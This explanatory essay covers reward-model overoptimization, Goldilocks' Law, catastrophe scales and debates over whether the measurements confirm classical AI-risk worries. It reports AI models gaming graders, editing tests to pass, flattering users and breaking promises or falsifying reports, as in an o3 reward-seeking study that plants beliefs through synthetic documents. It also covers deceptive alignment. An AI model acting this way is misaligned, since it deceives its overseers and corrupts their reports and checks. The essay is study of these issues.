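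In 2016, Yudkowsky listed several ways to escape edge instantiation. Developers could give an AI a goal that covers everything people value, limit how strongly it optimizes, or limit its impact on the world. Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns how much it takes to give the AI a good enough goal. They also prove a result about limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law.

Here the agent no longer maximizes the proxy alone. It starts from an even mix of the policies that look best to someone with no information about the environment or the true reward, and chooses a new mix to maximize

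λ × average proxy reward − KL(new mix ‖ starting mix)

This is the KL-penalized RLHF objective, with λ in place of 1/β. The theorem covers finite sets of policies and outcomes, and it requires some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. It guarantees that, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount will beat the contemporary value for some value of λ.

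An invented example shows how the same proxy can help and then harm. Suppose the starting mix contains a million policies that look equally good in advance:

- 900,000 ordinary policies have a true value of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0.
- 99,999 good policies have a true value of 0.9 and a proxy score of 1.
- One disastrous policy has a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 2.

As λ increases, the agent multiplies each policy's weight by exp(λ × proxy score) and rescales.

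| λ | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 6.5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 1.62 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

The proxy scores almost every policy accurately, so optimization first shifts weight from ordinary policies to good ones. Later it shifts weight to the one policy that the proxy scores far too high. A developer who tested 1,000 randomly chosen policies before optimizing would have only a 0.1% chance of finding that policy.

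On the confirmation view, this explains how a reward model could be useful today and still lead to disaster if fully optimized. Someone who holds this view wouldn't take the success of RLHF as evidence that its reward models are safe to maximize.

Goldilocks' Law, however, establishes only that a suitable proxy exists, not that every proxy has a safe range, and some of the proxies in earlier experiments had none. Nor can a developer use it to determine which λ to use, how large the gain will be, or how quickly performance will fall after the peak. A rise and fall in performance in an experiment is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't show that the system would reach a catastrophe if optimization continued.

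### Fixed goals and deployed models

Theorem 1 applies when the designer specifies the proxy once, before the agent learns about the environment, so it does not cover Christiano and colleagues' practice of collecting comparisons throughout training. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if the proxy keeps changing. The designer could react to what the agent does, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn about the designer's preferences from the environment. They leave open when such updates would be enough to avert catastrophe.

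Most current language models also differ from the theorem's agent in that developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, stop early, and deploy them with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that these systems "are not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective at deployment time." A model might still behave as if it were, and the researchers call for work on when frozen systems are safe. Their abstract says that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development. That claim concerns what would happen if a sufficiently capable agent fully optimized such an objective, not whether a deployed chatbot does so.

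### Three degrees of loss

A fall in true reward could mean that a system is less helpful than it was at its best, that it is worse than it was before optimization, or that it has caused a catastrophe. An experiment that reports only overoptimization may not distinguish these very different outcomes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later proposed a scale for measuring how bad a loss is.

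The top of the scale is the baseline value, the value people would expect if nobody deployed the agent. Anything lower is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

The lower reference point, the orthogonal value, is the expected value of a future that is unrelated to human preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution, the one with the shortest computer program. Marklund and colleagues illustrate it with the video game Minecraft, where players build with blocks. Suppose a person has spent a long time building a city. A short program that filled the world with random blocks, or with nothing but air, would destroy the city. That would still be better than the worst case, in which a malicious agent built whatever the person most detested.

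Performance is η-catastrophic, where η is a number from 0 to 1, if

performance ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value)

In one of their examples, an agent moves around a small grid. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good state people have already created, and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make without the agent. A performance of 7.7 would be detrimental but close to zero on the scale, while 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic because it undoes half of the benefit.

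This scale replaces the reference point that Marklund and colleagues used in the earlier paper, which was the performance of a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal, as in the primordial value. They now consider that reference point problematic because it depends on what such an agent would do, which isn't obvious. The change doesn't invalidate Theorem 1, but the theorem measures catastrophe against a baseline they no longer favor.

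The invented table of policies shows all three degrees of loss. At λ = 8, the true value has fallen from 0.89 to 0.87 but is still well above the starting value of 0.54. At λ = 12, it is 0.34, which is worse than not optimizing at all. If the value without any agent is also 0.54 and the orthogonal value is 0, performance is 0.37-catastrophic at λ = 12 and 0.95-catastrophic at λ = 15.

The published experiments mostly show the milder losses. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n scores fell from their peak, and the model that learned to fill its legal answers with jargon gave far fewer correct ones than before training. But a model can do worse than the base policy without falling below the baseline value, which is the value of having no model at all. A bad answer to a riddle, for example, does almost no harm if people ignore it.

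Deployed systems can do more harm. The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares cites a news report about a woman who had been managing her schizophrenia until ChatGPT convinced her to stop taking her medication, after which she went into crisis. She might well have been better off without the chatbot. The supplement also says AI has done substantial good, such as by helping with diagnoses that had stumped doctors. Cases like hers therefore don't establish that overall value fell below the baseline.

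None of the overoptimization experiments could have measured a catastrophic loss in this sense, because their policies only wrote text for a judge to score. A test would need an environment that contains something valuable, such as the city in Minecraft, and an agent capable of destroying it.

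## The view that the measurements soften the classical worry

The same experiments also support a more hopeful reading. Edge instantiation is a claim about the maximum of a flawed goal, while the experiments tracked policies as they moved toward that maximum. In many of them, optimizing a learned proxy improved results for much of the way, the later decline was gradual, and better proxies delayed it.

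When the decline is gradual, a policy can miss the peak by a fair margin and lose little of the gain. Under the best-of-n formula, a policy whose distance d is 30% short of the peak, or 30% past it, still has 91% of the maximum gain.

The measured failures also look ordinary, and none resembles a universe full of tiny smiley faces. Policies padded their answers, repeated stock phrases or flattered users. Even the strangest samples, from the policy at 250 nats, were recognizable summaries.

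The classical writers expected weak systems to be useful at first, so early gains don't contradict them. They could also object that a gentle slope near the start is weak evidence about the far end. Suppose the base policy gives some disastrous answer once in a billion draws, and the proxy ranks it above everything else. Best-of-60,000 would select it for about six prompts in 100,000. If the answer is 100 points worse than a normal one, on a scale where scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average would fall by 0.006, too little to notice. Best-of-a-billion would select it 63% of the time, and the average would fall by 63 points. The KL divergence would only have doubled, from about 10 nats to about 20, and no formula fitted to the first 10 nats could have predicted the fall.

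Supporters of the softening view therefore need a reason to think that such answers are very rare, that proxies won't favor them, or that developers won't optimize hard enough to find them. They have offered arguments for all three.

### Starting from a model of human text

Yudkowsky's imagined maximizer compares all the options it can find by score alone. A language model starts from probabilities learned from human writing, and RLHF with a KL penalty only reweights them, so an answer needs both a high score and a reasonable probability under the base policy.

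The KL divergence limits how far optimization can override that starting point. Take any kind of answer that has a total probability of ε under the base policy. A policy that has moved K nats can give that kind of answer with a probability of at most about

(K + log 2) / log(1/ε)

We can derive this by ignoring everything about an answer except whether it is of that kind, which cannot increase the KL divergence. If the optimized policy gives such answers with probability Q, the remaining divergence is at least Q × log(1/ε) − log 2, and it cannot exceed K.

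At 10 nats, a kind of answer with a base probability of 10^−20 can make up at most about 23% of the policy's output. Best-of-n is much more restricted, because the chance of getting such an answer in n draws is at most n times the base probability. For 60,000 draws, that is less than one in a quadrillion. This protection weakens as the policy moves further from the base policy. At 250 nats, a policy could always give answers that the base policy would give once in about 10^108 draws, so the starting point rules out very little.

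Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a broader version of the argument in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky reasons that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so an AI could turn out very unlike us. Pope replies that real data usually fills only a small part of the space it could occupy, and that training on human writing should keep AI systems within a small region fairly near human minds.

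Reward models also benefit from pretraining on human writing. They have already learned from it what people value, so they have less to learn from preference comparisons. But reward models with the same pretraining tend to share errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with ensembles.

The argument from the starting point also depends on how developers train their models. In the discussion under the forum post *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, one contributor expected AI systems in the next few years to get much of their ability from imitating people, but added that this reason for optimism weakens as reinforcement learning becomes more important.

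### Whether language models made values easier to specify

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2023 that language models had made one part of the classical problem easier. That part was specifying the right goal, which he separated from making an AI pursue it. He defined specifying the goal as producing a function that people can query and that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as a person does.

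Barnett argued that writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had presented both tasks as hard. They had cited edge instantiation and the complexity of human values as obstacles to specifying a goal. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares called the flooded cauldron story "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes their mother were farther from the center of a building, and a wish-granting device throws her out of it.

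GPT-4 didn't make mistakes like these. It generally followed the intention behind instructions and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. *Alignment is proven tractable*, another forum post, describes a hypothetical child who asks a language model where to find the farm their dog went to. The model correctly inferred that it should tell the child to ask their parents.

Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate function, meaning one about as good as a human judge. If so, the complexity of human values shows that developers should have AI learn values from data instead of writing them down, but it doesn't show that alignment is hard. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

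Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into the AI's preferences. Barnett replied that this rebutted a claim he had explicitly said he was not making.

Another participant then proposed a summary that Barnett accepted. In this summary, MIRI had argued that human values are a small target that an AI's goals would not hit by chance, but developers could now point to roughly the right target with a very short program that calls GPT and asks what is good. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that an instruction to phone a random person and ask them would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve much of the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language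 model could be part of the system and follow the system's reasoning at every step.

Soares's reply bears most directly on overoptimization. He thought the hard part was finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimizes for them, and that answering ethical questions as well as a person doesn't show that a system has found them. He doubted that people could name such concepts directly either, though careful people might do it indirectly, for instance by having an AI work out what humanity would want after long reflection. If the AI relied on a language model's picture of human reflection instead of on actual people, he expected small flaws in that picture to grow into large differences in the outcome. Barnett thought that GPT-4 could do nearly as well as ordinary people at this too, and that its successors would fix most of the remaining errors.

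The overoptimization experiments bear on this disagreement because a reward model is a working example of the kind of function Barnett described. People can query it about any answer, and it usually ranks ordinary answers sensibly. A policy that optimizes against it can still end up giving worse answers, so Soares is right that good judgment on ordinary cases isn't enough. Barnett's side can point out that better proxies withstand more optimization, which suggests that the problem shrinks as models learn more about what people want. The experiments don't show whether it shrinks as fast as optimization grows.

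### Learning values before dangerous abilities

Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, published "AI is easy to control" in late 2023. They estimated the risk of AI causing human extinction at about 1%. Part of their case is that an AI should learn human values well before it becomes dangerous. Nearly everyone in a society understands its values, and children learn them within a few years, so Belrose and Pope inferred that values can't be very complex. They expected that an AI that had learned them early would want to help people keep it moral as it grew more powerful.

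If this view is right, strong optimizers will not be given poor proxies. By the time an AI could search widely enough to find a disastrous answer, its reward model would give that answer a low score, and the AI itself would be motivated to avoid it.

Soares's *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argues that the essay confuses an AI's ability to figure out what people want with its caring about it. Pope replied in the comments that he and Belrose had meant that human values are easy for a network to learn and also easy for training to connect to its decisions, so an AI would be aligned before it was capable of destroying civilization. Soares's broader objection concerns what happens when circumstances change. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans went on to invent birth control. He wrote that squirrels don't use birth control, but that this tells us little about what smarter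 squirrels would do. Pope rejects such comparisons because he thinks evolution and the training of neural networks work too differently.

*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* disputes the inference that AI will be safe because human values are simple. It guesses that a description of those values would take less than a gigabyte, which an AI could learn easily but people still couldn't write down as a target for optimization. As a network becomes more capable, training might also replace its early, roughly moral habits with a more general way of pursuing goals. A wide range of goals could then earn high reward, so the new system wouldn't have to keep the old values.

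Belrose and Pope also wrote that current language models can already judge many complex actions that a superintelligence might take. *Some quick thoughts* replies that they can judge only the consequences that someone describes to them. Its example is a hypothetical superhuman AI that generates plans and carries out whichever ones a present-day language model approves. In the experiments' terms, this would be a very large search against a fixed proxy.

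Belrose and Pope expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, which would let the proxy improve along with the optimizer. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested such a chain, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one. The method helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modeling for ChatGPT.

Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was much more pessimistic about the risk than Pope and Belrose. Their case depends heavily on future AI being trained much as current language models are, while Byrnes expects systems that keep learning as they think, more as a brain does. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how a closer fit between motives and reward, which people usually hope for, can be dangerous in such systems. Training tends to make the AI's motives match its reward function ever more closely, including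 the function's mistakes. If the reward includes human feedback, the AI might decide to force people to give it good feedback.

### Whether the failures are human or alien

By 2025, both sides could point to several years of experience with deployed models. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on behalf of Mechanize, whose critics had said its work would destroy the world. They examined six kinds of incident that the book's online supplement cites as signs of alien motives, including ChatGPT's flattery, an Anthropic model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that praised Hitler. They argued that people also flatter, cheat and hold hateful views, so the incidents fit a theory of human motives better. They consider flattery and reward hacking the most plausible kinds of future risk because existing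 systems already show them. They expect developers to keep reducing such problems by releasing models, observing failures and correcting them.

Calling a failure human may help explain its origin, but it doesn't tell us how bad the failure could become, since fraud and tyranny are human too. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the book's supplement, argues that a few humanlike drives are not enough for a good future for people. For example, a superintelligence with something like human curiosity might preserve humanity but edit it to suit its own tastes, much as people might edit nature by removing parasites and the mosquitoes that kill children.

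The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more cautious version of the optimistic case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. Evolution couldn't make early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it, but a language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean early in its training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape its motives. Carlsmith also thinks that simple methods like RLHF have produced good behavior in situations somewhat unlike the training data, and that this is hard to reconcile with the view that AI minds are extremely alien.

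Carlsmith complains that worried observers often count bad incidents as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behavior as evidence that it is easy. But he also found some published samples of models' reasoning creepy, and he thinks their motives may plausibly turn out to be strange once people understand them better. That would matter for overoptimization, because strange motives make it harder to predict what a model will do when it faces unfamiliar options.

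### Whether small errors ruin everything

The classical argument is most alarming if even a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless future. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile in this way. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith restates the case in terms of extremal Goodhart. Two goals may agree closely about familiar options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the agreement could break down completely. Judged by the right goal, the option that scores highest on the wrong one would then be no better than an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to anyone.

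Carlsmith says this isn't conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He doesn't think Russell's remark about unconstrained variables is enough. He also cites Katja Grace, who asked what kinds of error machine learning actually makes. Faces could be called fragile, since one without a nose no longer looks like a typical human face, but networks trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose.

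The earlier example of dividing 100 units between x and y shows how much the result depends on the kind of error. The proxy there ignored y. Suppose instead that it includes y but gives it too little weight, and that the optimizer maximizes the proxy. The square-root column uses the proxy √x + w√y, and the logarithmic column uses ln x + w ln y, where w is the weight on y and its correct value is 1.

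| Weight w on y | True value √x + √y | True value ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |

Halving the weight reduces the true value by about 5% in the square-root version, even under complete optimization. In the logarithmic version, a weight of 1% is enough to prevent an unlimited loss. This supports the softening view, because a reward model trained on human judgments probably gives at least some weight to most things people care about. The table does not cover the other kind of error, in which a proxy greatly overrates unfamiliar options. An optimizer would select those options however well the proxy weighed everything else.

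Carlsmith's main challenge to the fragility argument is that it applies to any difference between two goals, however small, so it should apply between people as well. Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures include one in which people repeat a single perfect experience forever and another in which they live in pleasant simulations with no contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept such futures. Classical utilitarians want the most happiness and the least suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but under extreme optimization the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might find each other's ideal universe worthless.

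If small errors in a goal always ruin everything, then most people's values would be about as dangerous to one another as those of an AI that wants only paperclips. One could accept that conclusion, or reply that people would come to agree after enough reflection, though Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has defended. Value may also be less fragile than the argument implies. He thinks many people, given the power to shape the future, would create one far better than a future of paperclips. Whatever keeps human differences from being disastrous might also protect against some differences between people and AI, though AI systems could easily differ from us more than we differ from one another.

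Reward modeling raises the same problem on a small scale. The researchers in OpenAI's summarization project often disagreed about which summary was better, so a perfect model of one researcher's preferences would have been a flawed proxy for another's. If every such flaw were ruinous, even perfect learning wouldn't help. But at the modest levels of optimization used for the project's best summaries, pooled and inconsistent judgments were still useful.

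Carlsmith suggests that much of the worry comes from imagining a single agent, human or artificial, with unlimited power and no one able to correct it. People with different values live together partly because laws, rivals and shared norms limit what each can do. Advanced AI might remove those limits, so he doesn't conclude that AI is safe.

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimization of a slightly wrong long-term goal would leave a world of almost no value to people. But he argues that developers should build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, rather than systems that pursue such goals. Such a system has to behave well enough only on the inputs it meets, just as an image classifier can be useful even though specially altered pictures fool it. He acknowledges that an AI with some long-term goals might still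 look for the nearest strategy its other motives don't forbid. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach could work, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on it for systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

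## The view that the measurements concern a different problem

On a third reading, overoptimization in a language model is not a small case of edge instantiation. People who think the experiments confirmed the classical worry usually assume that it is, and so do people who think the experiments softened it. Edge instantiation concerns an agent that searches over states of the world for the maximum of its own goal. In the experiments, a training algorithm or a selection rule pushed a policy's outputs toward higher scores from a separate network.

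Suppose a policy has learned to pad its answers, and after training its developer swaps the reward model for one that scores short answers higher. The policy would keep padding unless it were trained further, because it doesn't use a reward model when it writes. The AI in Yudkowsky's cauldron story, by contrast, compares plans by their scores whenever it acts, so it would drop its old plan at once if someone changed its goal.

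| | Edge instantiation | Overoptimization experiments | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent's own | A score from outside the policy | The policy may not represent the score at all |
| Optimizer | The agent, as it plans | A training algorithm or best-of-n | The policy is the product of the search |
| Options | States of the world | Pieces of text | Text does little until someone acts on it |
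| Measure of pressure | How widely the agent searches | KL divergence or n | A policy can search widely without moving from its base |
| Failure | An extreme outcome at the maximum | Lower average quality, often well before the maximum | A lower average needn't include anything extreme |

KL divergence fits the classical argument badly. A base model that could already plan well might find a ruthless way to raise a company's profits as soon as someone asked it to raise them. Its KL divergence would be zero, which is where the fitted curves begin.

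### What a reward does during training

This reading relies mostly on an argument by Alex Turner, an AI researcher who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reinforcement learning won't usually produce such agents. His essay covers a family of algorithms that includes PPO, which Gao and colleagues used.

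Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater," because it only changes the network, while the word "reward" makes people think of pleasure. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The network is processing trash and cans at those moments, so the updates strengthen whatever recognizes trash and picks it up.

Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so could make it care about something else.

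Some learning algorithms come with proofs that they find the policy with the highest possible reward, which seems to imply that the robot must end up at the button. Turner replies that these proofs don't apply to real agents, which can't explore so thoroughly because an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

He also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that want reward. Like Soares, he compares training to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and no other object is red, training favors going to red objects as much as it favors seeking reward.

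All of this is compatible with the overoptimization curves. A policy can learn to end its summaries with "pls halp" because a reward model scored such endings well, without aiming to please the reward model. Turner advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize, because training won't produce an agent that maximizes the written objective. He wants them to ask how to build good ways of thinking into the agent instead. If he is right, Marklund and colleagues' bound on the information in a safe proxy concerns an agent that developers are unlikely to get.

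### The objective a model acquires

Hubinger and colleagues had drawn a related distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A training algorithm searches for network parameters that do well on a training objective, which they call the base objective. The resulting network might itself be an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans using an internal objective, which they call the mesa-objective. A network that acts without such a search has no mesa-objective. If a network does have one, it can differ from the base objective because training responds only to how the network performs.

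The overoptimization experiments compare a proxy with the true reward. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this comparison concerns outer alignment, the match between the base objective and what the designers want. Inner alignment is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and a curve of average scores doesn't measure it.

A model can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In one experiment, an agent playing a video game earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both goals led to the same behavior throughout training, so an overoptimization curve would have shown no decline.

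Hubinger and colleagues also described deceptive alignment, which resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn but happens during training. A deceptively aligned model could score very well on both the proxy and gold rewards while keeping a different objective.

In both accounts the danger depends on what the model has come to pursue. The score influences this but doesn't fully determine it, so a model could end up with bad motives under a perfect reward model or acceptable ones under a flawed one. Two policies with the same proxy score, gold score and KL divergence could have quite different motives.

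### Replies to the changed-subject argument

Someone can accept most of this and still think the classical worry survives. If a model acquires a goal that differs from what people value, and plans hard toward it, its plans will tend toward extremes just as if someone had written the goal down badly. The error is then in the network rather than the reward function, which makes it harder to inspect. Yudkowsky and Soares already focus mostly on goals of this kind.

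Developers can also build the search themselves, as they do with best-of-n. If the options were plans to carry out instead of pieces of text, the system would come close to the classical description, whatever the policy's motives. Turner's argument is about what training instills, so it doesn't rule out this case.

Other replies concern reinforcement learning more directly. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower form of Turner's claims but holds that the people who design the training do aim at reward, so they have a reason to fix poor exploration that keeps an agent from some rewarding behavior. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question asking for proofs or experiments, reports that the writer gwern went further and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

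The most direct reply is that a model may learn to seek reward itself. Turner himself expected agents to place some secondary value on reward, and he noted that a broad mix of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward. Such thoughts could help with both mazes and sonnets, whereas a trick for mazes helps only with mazes. He also wrote that he had not yet analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

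Leading developers now train pretrained models on many kinds of tasks, so both exceptions apply. Pretraining data includes text about rewards, graders and tests, so a language model can reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning. Training can then reinforce that reasoning whenever it leads to higher reward.

### Giving o3 contrasting beliefs

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, looked for this tendency in a real training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a program that tests code.

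A model that follows its developers and one that follows its grader act alike while the two agree, so good behavior can't show which one a model follows. The researchers therefore created a disagreement. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about a fictional world, and trained the model under study to predict the text. In that world, graders favored list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned about a world with the preferences swapped.

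The documents described what people and graders preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behavior to copy. The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize it as a test.

In early trials, the documents gave only one party's preference, and models inferred other parties' preferences. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law favored comprehensions and inferred that the leadership did too. The researchers removed this ambiguity by using documents in which two parties' preferences directly conflicted.

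The measure compares how often the two copies show a feature such as comprehensions:

gap = logit(rate if the grader prefers it) − logit(rate if the rival prefers it)

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). If the rates are 80% and 50%, the gap is log 4 − log 1, or 1.39. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps correctly indicated the favored party in nearly every case. However, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favored the grader.

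They then examined four checkpoints (saved versions) from a single reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers tested three points of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU regulations. This required training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint.

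Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over every rival rose between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

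Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise. The last column converts the difference to log-odds.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
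|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Its behavior hardly changed when it learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but it nearly stopped lying when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

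Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two more models trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the version of gpt-oss-120b that edited tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Redwood's version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

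The late o3 checkpoint responded to information about its grader, which a policy with a fixed habit of padding wouldn't do. Its behavior on the promise task comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, since it mostly gave up finishing the job when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But honesty is also a reason to keep a promise, so the task doesn't isolate reward-seeking. The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal.

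The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers needed many attempts to get the documents to work reliably, and they warn that if the method finds nothing in a new model, the cause might be a poor setup. Training on documents might also change a model in unintended ways.

That warning makes a later failure to replicate hard to interpret. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect didn't appear, either because o3's training was unusual in some respect or because the planted beliefs had less influence on Olmo's behavior.

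Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence that doesn't depend on planted beliefs. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished training tasks that were easier to exploit from those that were harder. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping the model earn reward.

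### Why variety might favor reward-seeking

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a general account of how such traits spread. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They report that the framework held up in tests on several reinforcement learning setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

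The arithmetic resembles the covariance rule for true reward, with a trait in place of quality. Suppose a share p of a model's outputs involve reasoning about reward, and these earn g more reward on average than the rest. The covariance between the trait and the reward is p × (1 − p) × g. With g = 0.3, it is 0.075 if half the outputs show the trait, 0.003 if one in a hundred does, and zero if none do. A useful trait can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

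*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a rule from evolutionary biology. In a small simulation, reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Traits that tended to accompany high quality became more common even though they didn't affect the reward, and traits that tended to accompany low quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread.

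Variety matters because some lessons carry over between tasks. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 training updates equally among several tasks. A trick that works on only one task is reinforced only by that task's updates. Suppose also that a tenth of the reinforcement for reward-seeking on any task carries over to each of the others. With one task, the trick and reward-seeking each get 1,000 updates' worth of reinforcement. With ten tasks, the trick gets 100 and reward-seeking gets 190 on each task. With 1,000 tasks, the trick gets 1 and reward-seeking gets about 101 on each task.

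*Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, develops this idea in a mathematical toy model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the simulated agent gets better at whichever approach it uses more. If reasoning about reward has an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as task-specific skill, it comes to dominate when the tasks are varied enough. The rarer such reasoning is at first, the more varied the tasks must be.

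The post's author calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic. One is that practicing a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve attempts that do involve thinking about reward. A commenter added that arithmetic probably generalizes well too and isn't reward-seeking. Variety might therefore favor harmless general skills at least as much as reward-seeking, and it might also favor other motives that do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some of these motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

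The o3 results don't test the prediction about variety, because the checkpoints differ in how long they had trained. A test has to hold the amount of training fixed and change the mix of tasks.

### What would make the two problems one

In the o3 experiment, the model chose among a few options, and the grader's approval weighed heavily in its choice. For this to become the classical problem, a model would have to search widely for ways to raise its score, including ways nobody had built into the task, such as taking control of the grader. It would also have to choose among them by score alone. The errors Gao and colleagues measured in reward models would then be errors in the model's own goal.

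For Apollo Research's framework to hold, training runs with equal computing but more varied tasks would have to produce more of this score-driven planning than any increase in general skill would explain. If they did, varying the tasks, which is one way developers make models more capable, would also turn them into the kind of agent that Yudkowsky described.

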